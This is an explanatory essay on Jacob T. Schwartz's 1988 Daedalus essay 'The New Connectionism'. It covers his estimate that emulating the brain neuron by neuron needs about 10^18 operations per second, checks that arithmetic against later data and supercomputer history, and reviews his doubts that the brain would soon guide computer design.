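# Jacob T. Schwartz's 1988 essay "The New Connectionism" and its estimate of the brain's computing rate

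## What was "The New Connectionism", and why was it written?

"The New Connectionism: Developing Relationships Between Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence" is an essay by the American mathematician and computer scientist Jacob T. Schwartz (1930–2009). It appeared in 1988 in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, on pages 123 to 141 of the issue titled *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 117, number 1). Schwartz estimated that a computer emulating the human brain neuron by neuron might need as many as 10^18 (a billion billion) arithmetic operations per second. He also thought that computer scientists would eventually have much to offer neuroscience, but that neuroscience was unlikely to guide computer design soon.

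Connectionism is an approach to explaining or building intelligence with networks of many simple, neuron-like units. The strengths of the connections between units store the network's knowledge. By 1988, this old idea had suddenly become fashionable again.

### Neurons, networks and rules

A neuron is a cell that sends signals to other cells through junctions called synapses. The signal is usually a spike, a brief electrical pulse. A spike that reaches a synapse typically releases a chemical that either raises the voltage inside the receiving neuron (excites it) or lowers the voltage (inhibits it). The receiving neuron combines these effects and sends a spike of its own if the total exceeds a threshold. Synapses differ in strength, so some inputs count more than others. The modellers borrowed only these features, though Schwartz stressed that real neurons do much more.

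An artificial neural network does the same thing in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it as consisting of units, which correspond to neurons, and weights, which are numbers that measure the strength of the connections and model the effects of synapses. In the simplest version, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 on both connections. With a threshold of 1.5, it switches on only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, it switches on when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". Neither rule is written into the network explicitly. Training a network means adjusting the weights until its outputs are correct.

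Most AI researchers of the time worked differently. They wrote knowledge as symbols and explicit rules, and their programs applied the rules or searched through possible combinations of them. This school's commercial success was the expert system, a program built from the if-then rules of human specialists. The US Navy had one called FRESH, which tracked the readiness of its ships in the Pacific. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the Pentagon's machine intelligence programme, reports that by 1987 FRESH did in ninety minutes what usually took the fleet's staff fifteen hours.

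An engineer can find a bad rule in an expert system and correct it. In a connectionist network, a single piece of knowledge may be spread over many weights, and each weight may serve many pieces of knowledge, so there is often no single place to look for an error. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, contrasted hard rules with soft numerical constraints that a network satisfies all at once. He didn't think either account had to be rejected. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), he argued that competence that looks rule-governed can emerge from a network of soft constraints, which is why actual behaviour tends to depart from the rules.

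### How connectionism faded and came back

Networks of this kind had been famous once before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed trainable networks that he called perceptrons. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what the simplest such networks cannot do.

For example, no single unit can switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. Say the weights are a and b, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t is at least 0. Either input alone must switch the unit on, so a and b are each greater than t. Their sum is therefore greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit switches on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off. Minsky and Papert proved far more general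 results, for instance that a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of its inputs are on only if at least one of its feature detectors is connected to every input.

Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One middle unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and the output unit gives the first a positive weight and the second a negative one. So the book's proofs didn't rule out neural networks in general, though many people read it as if they did. Papert retold the episode as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, his contribution to the Daedalus issue. In it, two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial, fall out. The artificial sister, who builds her models from computer programs, wants the research money of "Lord DARPA" for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival.

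Papert, who had a stake in the dispute, admitted in Daedalus that there had been some hostility behind the research, and that part of the drive came from a belief that work on neural networks was wasting money and effort. He conceded that the book was misleading where it suggested that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of connectionism. He still thought the claims for the newer networks were seriously exaggerated.

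The harder problem had been how to train the middle units, since the trainer knows the right answer only for the output. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published in 1986, brought wide attention to a solution called backpropagation. It measures the error at the output and works backwards through the network, changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Papert called the two volumes the connectionist manifesto. Also in 1986, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg presented NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud.

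Schwartz's account of "the new connectionism" has two parts, and neither mentions backpropagation. (Nor does the rest of the essay. The learning rule he discusses at length is Donald Hebb's from the 1940s, in which a synapse grows stronger if its input arrives while the receiving neuron is active.)

Schwartz began with massive parallelism, the view that the brain gets its speed from hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons working at once. The evidence is that a coherent perception forms in little more than ten times the reaction time of a single neuron, which is too little time for a long series of steps. This counts against any theory in which the eye's data goes through a serial search. Schwartz reasoned that if the senses don't work by serial search, higher thought may not either, though AI-inspired psychology between 1960 and 1980 typically assumed it did.

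The other part, about memory, is that the brain stores knowledge in its structure, as patterns of excitatory and inhibitory synaptic strengths spread across many connections, rather than in anything like a computer program. The relative sizes of these strengths determine how activity flows.

Schwartz saw behind both parts a materialist premise that most AI researchers shared, that "mind" is a name for the information processing of a physical brain. If that is right, studying the brain should be of some use to people who want to build minds. According to Schwartz, the computer scientists moving into neuroscience hoped to supply experimental neuroscientists with theory, much as theoretical physicists do for experimental physicists. Some also hoped to use knowledge of the brain to design a new kind of highly parallel computer, the neural net machine. Schwartz assessed both hopes in the essay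 and viewed the first much more favorably.

### The Daedalus issue

Nobody had planned an issue about connectionism. At a planning meeting in late 1985, no one predicted that the subject would soon dominate discussion of AI, and Papert, who attended, recalled that he would have expressed disbelief if anyone had. By the time the authors were writing, the subject had reached the *New York Times Book Review*.

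Stephen Graubard, the editor of Daedalus, wanted the issue to include several generations of researchers and also their critics. The Los Alamos National Laboratory gave the journal a grant and the use of its conference rooms, where the authors met for what Graubard called "animated and contentious" discussions of early drafts. In his preface, he thanked the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota for helping to persuade the Academy to go ahead. Rota had been Schwartz's student, and both men sat on the issue's advisory committee, which may partly explain how Schwartz, a specialist in parallel computing, came to write about neurons.

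The contributors disagreed widely. Papert rejected the idea, which he found among both connectionists and programmers, that one universal mechanism explains all intelligence. He pointed out that knowing how life began does not tell a biologist why tigers have stripes. Jack Cowan and David Sharp, who had both worked on neural network models, surveyed the field in the essay just before Schwartz's, and they cite the papers on backpropagation that his essay omits.

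George Reeke and Gerald Edelman, biologists at Rockefeller University, argued that so-called neural network computing took its inspiration from statistical physics and engineering and very little from biology. In their view, both old and new AI assumed that the world is already sorted into categories, when the real problem is how a brain forms categories at all. They proposed that it does so through a process of selection among groups of neurons. Schwartz admired Edelman's laboratory work on how growing nerve cells find their way and relied on it in his essay, but he offered no rival theory of the brain.

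W. Daniel Hillis, who designed a massively parallel computer called the Connection Machine, thought intelligence might emerge from many simple interactions. His *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* contains a fable in which apes and the songs they imitate evolve together until their partnership becomes human intelligence. David Waltz thought truly intelligent machines were possible, but expected them to need hardware very different from ordinary digital computers and to rely more on associative memory than on logic. In the same volume, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended mathematical logic, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam contributed an essay titled "Much Ado About Not Very Much".

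### The author

Schwartz was a mathematician, not a neuroscientist. He made his name in functional analysis, above all with *Linear Operators*, the three-volume treatise he and Nelson Dunford published between 1958 and 1970. Davis and Schonberg (2011) write in *Jacob Theodore Schwartz*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, that throughout his life he rapidly absorbed the current literature of fields new to him and then contributed to them. When his colleague Peter Lax asked how he had taught a course on a subject he hardly knew, Schwartz answered that he had taken the leading books out of the library the summer before. "The New Connectionism" reads as though he had learned neuroscience the same way.

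He moved into computing in the 1960s and founded New York University's computer science department in 1969. There he designed SETL, a programming language based on mathematical sets, which lets a programmer state an algorithm almost as a mathematician would and leave efficiency for later. In 1978 he described an "ultracomputer" of 16,000 processors, which became the basis of the NYU Ultracomputer project. Over the following decade, the project developed hardware and software for parallel computing, including "fetch and add", an operation that lets a processor read a shared number and increase it in a single indivisible step. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2011), almost all later parallel systems included this operation. Schwartz therefore assessed neural net machines as the designer of a competing kind of parallel computer, which gave him expertise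 and perhaps also a bias.

Schwartz's byline in Daedalus gives only his post at NYU's Courant Institute. By the time the issue appeared, he was also director of the Information Science and Technology Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which gave him a good deal of power over American AI research. Some short biographies say he started there in 1986. Roland and Shiman date his start to November 1987 and list Saul Amarel as director from June 1986 until then, and Davis and Schonberg place Schwartz's two-year leave from NYU in 1987–1989. The later date is almost certainly right. Since the issue's contributors had discussed drafts beforehand, Schwartz probably wrote most of the essay before he took the job.

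Schwartz's work at DARPA fits the essay fairly well. Roland and Shiman, who relied on interviews and incomplete access to the agency's records, report that he considered AI possible in principle but far from ready. He thought computers were too slow for the necessary algorithms and the field lacked fundamental ideas, which a crash programme could not produce. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He preferred to wait for an opportunity, as a surfer waits for a wave, and the one he saw was parallel computer architecture.

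The office's combined budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon remembered presenting three years of measured progress and being told that Schwartz saw no new ideas. But Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly, and Schwartz was not solely responsible for the cuts, because Craig Fields, then DARPA's deputy director for research, pressed him to cut more. Schwartz also raised spending on speech recognition and started new programmes in neural modelling and in machine learning that included neural networks. These programmes were consistent with his doubts about neural net machines, because he doubted that anyone knew enough about the brain to copy it in hardware, which is a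 reason to fund research on the brain.

Schwartz had set out a more general scepticism in "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", an article for the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1987). McCarthy disliked it and wrote Schwartz a rebuttal, *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, dated December 1987. As McCarthy understood the article, Schwartz wanted researchers to extract sharp algorithmic problems from AI's confused goals and solve them, and he blamed the weakness of AI programs mainly on combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each further step. McCarthy replied that chess programs had improved through tricks such as alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play once it cannot affect the choice of move, and that hardly any of those tricks had come from conventional mathematics. He argued that the main obstacle was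 that nobody yet knew how to express what people know in a form that a program could use.

This is a critic's paraphrase, and McCarthy hedged it ("the opinion I think you expressed"). If it is roughly fair, the article and the Daedalus essay reflect the same preference for algorithms that people design deliberately over attempts to imitate a mind or a brain. The article's targets included MYCIN, a well-known medical expert system, so by early 1988 Schwartz had criticised both the established school of AI and the most ambitious plans of its challengers.

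## How did Schwartz arrive at his figure for the brain?

Schwartz wanted to show computer scientists what they would face if they moved into neuroscience. Near the start of the essay, he gave what he called "a few intimidating estimates" of the brain's size and speed. He calculated them all by simple multiplication and thought most were uncertain by a factor of about 100.

### From one neuron to 10^18

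Schwartz put the number of neurons at about 100 billion (10^11), "possibly even ten times as many". He then asked how much information each one sends. As far as anyone knew, the nervous system makes no use of a spike's exact height or shape, or of its arrival time to within about two milliseconds. He therefore counted each spike as one bit and took a neuron's output to be about 100 bits per second. For the whole brain, this gives

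10^11 neurons × 100 bits per second = 10^13 bits per second.

This is his estimate of the brain's internal "bandwidth", the rate at which its neurons send out information, "give or take a factor of 100". His own timing limit would allow a somewhat higher figure. Two-millisecond precision divides a second into 500 slots, each with or without a spike, so a neuron could in principle send up to 500 bits per second. This fivefold difference is well within his margin of error.

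A neuron can have 10,000 inputs, or synapses, though some have far fewer and others have 100,000. At 10,000 each, 10^11 neurons have 10^15 synapses. Schwartz allowed one byte (eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 levels) for the long-term strength of each synapse and four more bytes for its short-term state.

The four extra bytes are there because an incoming signal, besides slightly changing the receiving neuron's voltage, can set off enzyme reactions. These can make the neuron more or less responsive for anywhere from fifty milliseconds to several days, or even permanently. A neuron may respond more strongly for a few tens of milliseconds and then more weakly for a longer period. An emulation would therefore have to record recent activity at every synapse.

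The last step is the arithmetic. In Schwartz's scheme, a neuron combines about 10,000 bytes of input with 40,000 bytes of synapse state, 100 times a second:

(10,000 + 40,000) bytes × 100 per second = 5 × 10^6 bytes per second.

He judged that this would take, "very roughly", 10 million operations per second. That is two operations per byte, or ten per synapse at each update. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the figure for the whole brain:

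10^7 operations per second × 10^11 neurons = 10^18 operations per second.

Schwartz wrote that the rate needed for neuron-by-neuron emulation "may be as high as" this figure. He added in parentheses that a computer might get by with rates "many orders of magnitude lower" if anyone could work out the logic behind all this activity and have the computer represent only that logic. For example, a computer that imitates a pocket calculator transistor by transistor needs thousands of operations for every sum, but a programmer who knows that the calculator is adding can replace them all with one. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a much lower figure by starting from what a piece of the nervous system accomplishes.

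### Checking the arithmetic

Schwartz put the brain's long-term memory at about 10^16 bytes, which doesn't follow from his other estimates, since 10^15 synapses at one byte each hold only 10^15 bytes. The essay doesn't settle where the extra factor of ten came from. He may have used his upper figure for the number of neurons, which is ten times as large and would give exactly 10^16 bytes. Assuming 10^11 neurons with 100,000 inputs each would give the same result. He may also have rounded generously, since he says the short-term data come to roughly the same amount, and four bytes at each of 10^15 synapses make 4 × 10^15 bytes.

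If Schwartz did use the larger neuron count for memory, he should have used it for computing too, which would have given 10^19 operations per second. He never states that figure, though a reader can derive it by carrying "possibly even ten times as many" through the calculation.

The larger count looks odder now than it did in 1988. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that published estimates ran from 3 billion neurons in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981, and settled on 100 billion only around 1991, with no clear study behind the number. In 2009, researchers who had counted cell nuclei in four male brains reported an average of 86 billion, which became the standard figure. Goriely, a mathematician, thinks four brains are too few to support it. A second group, led by Roberto Lent, had found an average of 67 billion in five elderly women, and Goriely concludes that the true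 average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the standard figure. The dispute barely matters for Schwartz's purposes, because the total stays between 6.1 × 10^17 and 9.9 × 10^17 across Goriely's full range.

The number of synapses makes more difference. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* cites a study of five young men that found an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, infers from such counts that the neocortex holds at least a third of the brain's synapses. The whole brain would then have between about 160 and 500 trillion, so Schwartz's figure of 10^15, or 1,000 trillion, was probably too high by a factor of two to six.

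Schwartz's most important input is the rate of 100 per second, which he used both for the spikes a neuron sends and for the updates an emulation performs. This is almost certainly much too high for an average firing rate. AI Impacts estimates that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 2 times per second, and treats 100 as a high upper bound. Its main argument is that spikes use a lot of energy, and the cortex consumes only enough for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Scaling this up by volume and energy use gives about 0.29 for the whole brain. Experimenters who record from individual neurons often report higher rates, but they tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which may be 90 percent of all neurons. AI Impacts describes its own reasoning as relatively weak, but its estimate would have to be too low by a factor of at least fifty for the average to be 100.

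A lower firing rate reduces the computation needed to emulate the brain if the program does its ten operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives there. With 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the total falls to between 10^15 and 2 × 10^16 operations per second. The program then has to calculate in a single step how the synapse's state has changed since the last spike, which is easy for simple decay and harder for the enzyme effects. If the program instead updates every synapse on a fixed clock, the firing rate doesn't affect the total. Schwartz's description fits a fixed clock better. In that case his 100 updates per second may be too few, since an emulation that tracked spikes to the nearest two milliseconds would need 500.

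The figure of ten operations per synapse has the least support of any number in the calculation, and Schwartz doesn't say what the operations are. The simplest artificial unit needs only two, a multiplication and an addition. A detailed model of the chemistry at a synapse could need far more than ten.

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as Schwartz had them.

| Changed input | Operations per second |
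|---|---|
| None (Schwartz's figure) | 10^18 |
| 10^12 neurons | 10^19 |
| 86 billion neurons | 8.6 × 10^17 |
| 1.6–5 × 10^14 synapses | 1.6–5 × 10^17 |
| Two operations per synapse per update | 2 × 10^17 |
| 500 updates per second | 5 × 10^18 |
| Work only when a spike arrives, 0.1–2 spikes per second | 10^15 – 2 × 10^16 |

Only the last row falls outside the factor of 100 that Schwartz allowed himself, and only partly. But several of the corrections would lower his figure, and their effects multiply if they are all correct, so he was sensible to write "as high as".

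### The forecast for supercomputers

Schwartz then compared the brain with the largest supercomputers he expected over the next decade. He thought they would probably not exceed 10^12 operations per second, a millionth of his figure for the brain.

Supercomputers did exceed 10^12 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) in the late 1990s, but not by much. The first was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Mattson and Henry report in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* that it reached 1.06 × 10^12 FLOPS in December 1996, before Intel had finished installing it, and 1.34 × 10^12 the following June. Both speeds were measured with Linpack, which times a computer solving a large system of linear equations. ASCI Red was still the only machine with a measured speed above 10^12 in the November 1998 TOP500 list, which uses the same test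 to rank the world's fastest computers (TOP500, 1998).

A few other machines could exceed Schwartz's limit by a different measure. Seager (1999), in *An ASCI Terascale Simulation Environment Implementation*, describes Blue-Pacific, an IBM machine for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which ran a turbulence simulation at 1.2 × 10^12 operations per second in September 1998. Its theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every processor were always busy, was 3.9 × 10^12. Schwartz's limit was therefore too low by a factor of 1.3 on measured Linpack speed and almost four on peak speed. That is a good result for a ten-year forecast in such a fast-growing field. As late as 1990, the record Mattson and Henry list was only 2.6 × 10^9.

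Schwartz was also unlucky, because his forecast would probably have held without the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, a $900 million programme that the US Department of Energy launched in 1995 to maintain nuclear weapons by simulation instead of test explosions. The department paid for faster machines, including ASCI Red and Blue-Pacific, because it couldn't wait for the industry to produce them. The fastest computer outside the programme on the November 1998 list, a Cray T3E belonging to the US government, reached 0.89 × 10^12.

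Schwartz's storage forecast did hold, narrowly. He thought a supercomputer was unlikely to have more than 1 percent of the brain's storage capacity within the decade. He put the brain's capacity at 10^16 bytes, so 1 percent is 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. A large disk in 1988 held about 10^9 bytes, and several hundred of them would have held less than a hundredth of those 100 terabytes, so he was assuming that disks would improve enormously. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, ASCI Red had 12.5 terabytes of disk. Seager gives Blue-Pacific 62.5 terabytes of shared disk and another 17 attached to its processing nodes, for a total of 0.8 percent of Schwartz's figure for the brain.

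A computing centre's archive could be much larger. NERSC's *1998 Annual Report* says that the centre, which serves researchers funded by the Department of Energy, had expanded its mass storage to 600 terabytes, or 6 percent. But Schwartz was writing about supercomputers "equipped with hundreds of storage disks", so it seems fairer to judge him on those.

### When did computers pass 10^18?

In May 2022, Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first to pass an exaflop (10^18 FLOPS) on Linpack. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives its score as 1.102 exaflops. The millionfold increase from ASCI Red had taken a little over 25 years, a doubling about every fifteen months.

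In the newest list, published on 16 November (TOP500, 2026), the Chinese machine LineShine ranks first at 2.198 exaflops, about twice Schwartz's figure. It has now led two lists in a row (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). Four other machines reach at least one exaflop, the slowest being JUPITER Booster in Germany at exactly 1.000, but none of the five is close to 10^19.

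These scores are for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) explains that simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need this accuracy for most of their data, whereas machine learning gets good results with 32 bits and increasingly with fewer. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip designed for them can do many more operations per second. This is why the computing rates AI companies advertise look so much larger than supercomputer scores. Google claims 42.5 exaflops for one pod (a large cluster) of its Ironwood chips, but R&D World points out that this figure relies on low-precision formats.

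The gap varies from machine to machine, so no fixed factor converts one measure to the other. The HPL-MxP test lets a computer do most of the work on a Linpack-like problem at low precision and then refine the answer. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists El Capitan, at Livermore, at 16.7 exaflops on this test, about nine times its 1.809 on ordinary Linpack. LineShine, which has no special low-precision hardware, gains only a factor of 3.6, to 7.92, and drops from first place to fourth. Lockwood also notes in *HPL-MxP* that going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a machine's score on the same problem, and that the rules now forbid anything below 16 bits for this reason.

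Schwartz counted "elementary" operations on quantities he stored in single bytes, so a low-precision rate is arguably the better match for his 10^18. Computers passed that rate at low precision before Frontier. TOP500 reports that the Japanese machine Fugaku had already scored about 2 exaflops on the mixed-precision test.

But both tests probably overstate how fast the machines would run an emulation of the kind Schwartz described. Linpack reuses each number many times once the processor has fetched it from memory, while the emulation would do only about two operations per byte. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a test that depends much more on how quickly a machine can move data. LineShine leads that ranking too, with 0.022 exaflops, a hundredth of its Linpack score and about a forty-fifth of Schwartz's figure. The speed of a neuron-by-neuron emulation would probably fall between the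 HPCG and Linpack speeds.

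## Why did Schwartz doubt that the brain would soon guide computer design?

Schwartz doubted neural net machines, which were meant to imitate the nervous system in hardware, mainly because nobody in 1988 had a description of what the brain computes. Even a computer fast enough to emulate the brain would need one. He limited his doubt to hardware and to the near term, and never argued that a network trained on examples couldn't do useful work.

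### What the brain's wiring suggested

Schwartz thought the connectionists' favourite clue about the brain, that perception takes few successive steps, was weak evidence. A neuron is much more complicated than an electronic switch, so one step by a neuron might be worth ten or more by switches, and a response that takes a tenth of a second might correspond to a hundred or more switch steps. Knowing that an unfamiliar machine with trillions of parts finishes in a few hundred steps hardly narrows down how it works. Schwartz could easily imagine ways in which neurons might produce intelligence, but there were hundreds of such ideas and no evidence to choose between them.

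Researchers knew a little more about the senses. Neighbouring cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to neighbouring points on the retina, and cells in the early auditory system are arranged by the pitch they respond to. The brain seems to turn one image-like sheet of data into another, making useful features such as edges explicit. Beyond these early stages, nobody could match a neuron's activity to any specific property of the stimulus.

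Schwartz also doubted that a growing brain could connect one particular neuron to another, as a chip maker connects transistors. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, has a growth cone at its tip, which puts out about twenty tiny feet at random. The feet stick to nearby cells and pull the cone towards the stickiest surface, until the cone meets a cell with the right chemical marker and turns into a synapse. This process can follow a general rule, such as "connect to any cell of type B near this spot".

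Other evidence suggested loose wiring. About 15 percent of a newborn mammal's neurons die in early infancy, many apparently because they have connected wrongly. When experimenters cut the axons that supply a region, nearby neurons sprout and form connections there that they wouldn't normally make. Schwartz compared this to grass spreading over an empty field.

The most efficient parallel algorithms need exact wiring and timing. Schwartz described them as a "massively parallel square dance", in which each number must be paired with the right one at the right moment, and one mistimed step can make the whole result meaningless. He didn't think a loosely wired brain could run them, or that evolution could produce them. Evolution works by small changes that must each bring some advantage, so it can't produce an algorithm that is useless until every part is in place.

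Schwartz overstated the point about timing when he wrote that there was no evidence of anything other than "perfect asynchrony" in the nervous system. Physiologists had known since the 1920s about the alpha rhythm, a wave of about ten cycles per second that arises when the activity of many neurons rises and falls together. Cowan and Sharp cite work on it from the 1950s in *Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence*. Still, such a slow rhythm is very different from a computer's clock, which synchronizes millions of switches.

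The same issue also included something close to a counterexample to his evolutionary argument. Hillis had bred sorting programs in a computer simulation. Each program was a pattern of comparisons and exchanges, and its chance of survival depended on how accurately and efficiently it sorted numbers. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands had evolved very efficient programs, and Hillis didn't understand in detail how they worked. Sorting is a good example of the choreographed procedures Schwartz had in mind, but a program that sorted only partly correctly could presumably still beat its rivals, so evolution could improve the programs gradually. Schwartz's argument applies only to algorithms with no useful intermediate versions, and there may be fewer of those than he thought.

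### Did the brain learn by Hebb's rule?

Because so little was known about the brain's wiring, many theorists preferred to assume that the brain starts out more or less blank and learns by changing its synapses. They usually explained this learning with Hebb's rule, under which a synapse grows stronger when the neurons it connects are active together. Schwartz agreed that the rule was appealing and that no available evidence contradicted it, but he found hard support for it in only a few regions of the brain, above all the cerebellum.

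Experimenters can train an animal to blink at a sound by repeatedly following the sound with a puff of air to the eye. They found that the training still worked if they replaced the sound, the puff or both with direct electrical stimulation of the cerebellum's inputs. They traced the learning to one class of synapse on large neurons called Purkinje cells. David Marr and James Albus had proposed years earlier that the cerebellum worked in roughly this way, partly because its anatomy resembles the layout of certain computer memories.

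In experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, Eric Kandel found changes that seemed to happen on the transmitting side of the synapse, whereas Hebb had assumed that they happened on the receiving side. Schwartz concluded that theorists who began with learning had chosen "a particularly dark area of neuroscience".

Schwartz's survey left out some of the best evidence for Hebb's rule. Cowan and Sharp cite a 1973 experiment by Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo, who stimulated a pathway into the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found that its synapses stayed stronger long afterwards. But evidence from the cerebellum supports the rule less well than Schwartz suggested, because the best-known change there is that synapses weaken when both inputs are active together, whereas the rule predicts that they strengthen.

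### The case against neural net machines

Schwartz gave three arguments against modeling computers on the brain. One was that too little was known about how the brain works. Even the best-understood senses were mostly a mystery, and he wrote that "we know essentially nothing" about the rest of the brain, so any claim that a particular machine imitated a nervous system was conjecture.

Another reason was that brains and chips have different strengths. The brain is three-dimensional and gives each neuron tens or hundreds of thousands of connections, but it has to tolerate a lot of bad wiring. Chips of the time were essentially flat and usually allowed only a few tens of connections per active element, but their wiring was almost perfect and they ran in close synchrony. An engineer who copied the brain would therefore give up the chip's precise wiring and timing, and would struggle to reproduce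 the brain's dense connections.

Finally, Schwartz pointed out that all the major parallel computers then under construction used highly artificial designs. The Connection Machine, for instance, linked its processors partly as a hypercube. Each node in a hypercube has a binary address and is wired directly to every node whose address differs from its own by one digit, so a message can cross a network of 4,096 nodes in at most twelve steps. His own university's Ultracomputer used an omega network, which routes messages through successive layers of switches. Evolution had probably reached only a tiny fraction of the patterns that designers could think of and use.

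This last argument seems the weakest. It shows that artificial designs worked, but almost nobody had tried brain-like designs at scale. He was more convincing when he complained that enthusiasts had described their proposed machines only obscurely and had offered no serious argument for their "vast potential".

He made one exception, for the electronic sensors of Carver Mead at the California Institute of Technology. A digital circuit treats each voltage as either high or low. Mead's analog circuits used the voltage itself as a number, accurate to a digit or more, so a few transistors could do an approximate multiplication that would take hundreds in a digital circuit.

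Analog computing had been losing ground for decades because each extra digit of precision is expensive and stored voltages drift. Mead saw that neither problem matters much for sensors, since sound and light arrive as analog signals of limited precision and the first stages of processing need little memory. He had built a sound analyser modelled on the inner ear and a motion detector structured like the retina. Schwartz thought this might open a new direction in electronics, but he didn't regard it as "silicon neuroscience", noting that the sound analyser copied the mechanics of the ear rather than the neurons that receive its output.

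### What the connectionists could reply

Connectionists could answer that one can borrow a general idea from the brain without understanding the brain. In their 1986 *Nature* paper on backpropagation, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams said that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". They valued it for what the middle units learned.

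In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the relative. It learned from 100 of the 104 possible facts and got the other four right. Each person had a separate input unit, and nothing in the input marked nationality or generation. Although the researchers hadn't programmed these features, one middle unit came to distinguish English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

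Cowan and Sharp also thought it highly unlikely that the brain used anything like backpropagation, but they expected networks trained with it to give neuroscientists useful clues. They described a network by Richard Andersen and David Zipser that learned to work out an object's position relative to the head from the position of the eye and of the image on the retina. After fewer than 1,000 trials, its middle units responded much like neurons in the part of a monkey's cortex that does this. Computer scientists were already using backpropagation, which Schwartz left out, to give neuroscience the kind of theoretical help he hoped for.

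Crick (1989) raised the biological objection again in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, pointing out that backpropagation seems to need information to travel backwards along the axon, which real neurons aren't known to do. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) notes that researchers used the method successfully anyway, and that neuroscientists have neither found a mechanism for it in the brain nor ruled one out. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) describes connectionism as physiologically implausible for most of its history, "sometimes deliberately so".

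None of this refutes Schwartz's case against brain-like hardware, but it does suggest that he should have looked for the brain's influence in software, because a neural network can run as a program on an ordinary computer. In the same issue, Waltz said such networks ran efficiently on the Connection Machine, one of the artificial designs on Schwartz's list.

### How neural networks succeeded

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) observes that connectionist models of one kind or another are now the computational basis of large language models. These models still learn by backpropagation, and *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists several ways in which that method differs from biology. For example, backpropagation uses the same weights to send signals forwards and errors backwards, whereas synapses generally work in one direction, and it separates training from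 use. The survey nevertheless calls it the state of the art for training networks.

Most networks also ignore the variety of real neurons and the effects of neurotransmitters and hormones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Schwartz had mocked theorists who treat all neurons as identical, comparing them to an investigator who assumes that every chip in an unknown computer is the same because they look alike. His criticism is fair when applied to a theory of the brain, but the simplification turned out not to matter much for building useful machines.

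The hardware behind modern AI fits Schwartz's expectations well, because it runs brain-inspired networks using the kind of processing he considered least brain-like. Researchers train most networks on GPUs, which are precise digital chips, originally for graphics, that do thousands of small calculations at once. Other AI chips use systolic arrays, which *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) describes as arrays of cores that keep a program's parameters in local memory and pass only the changing data between them. Google builds its AI chips, including Ironwood, around grids of this type, and a clock keeps the numbers in step as they move through. This is very close to the square dance that Schwartz thought no brain could perform.

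The connectionist idea of distributed, learned knowledge did much better than the essay suggests. Schwartz discussed learning only as a theory of the brain and gave no hint that it might become the main way to build AI. Neuroscience did eventually guide computing, though mostly through a simplified model of the neuron that was already decades old in 1988. Olin-Ammentorp says that many later advances have no clear parallel in biology.

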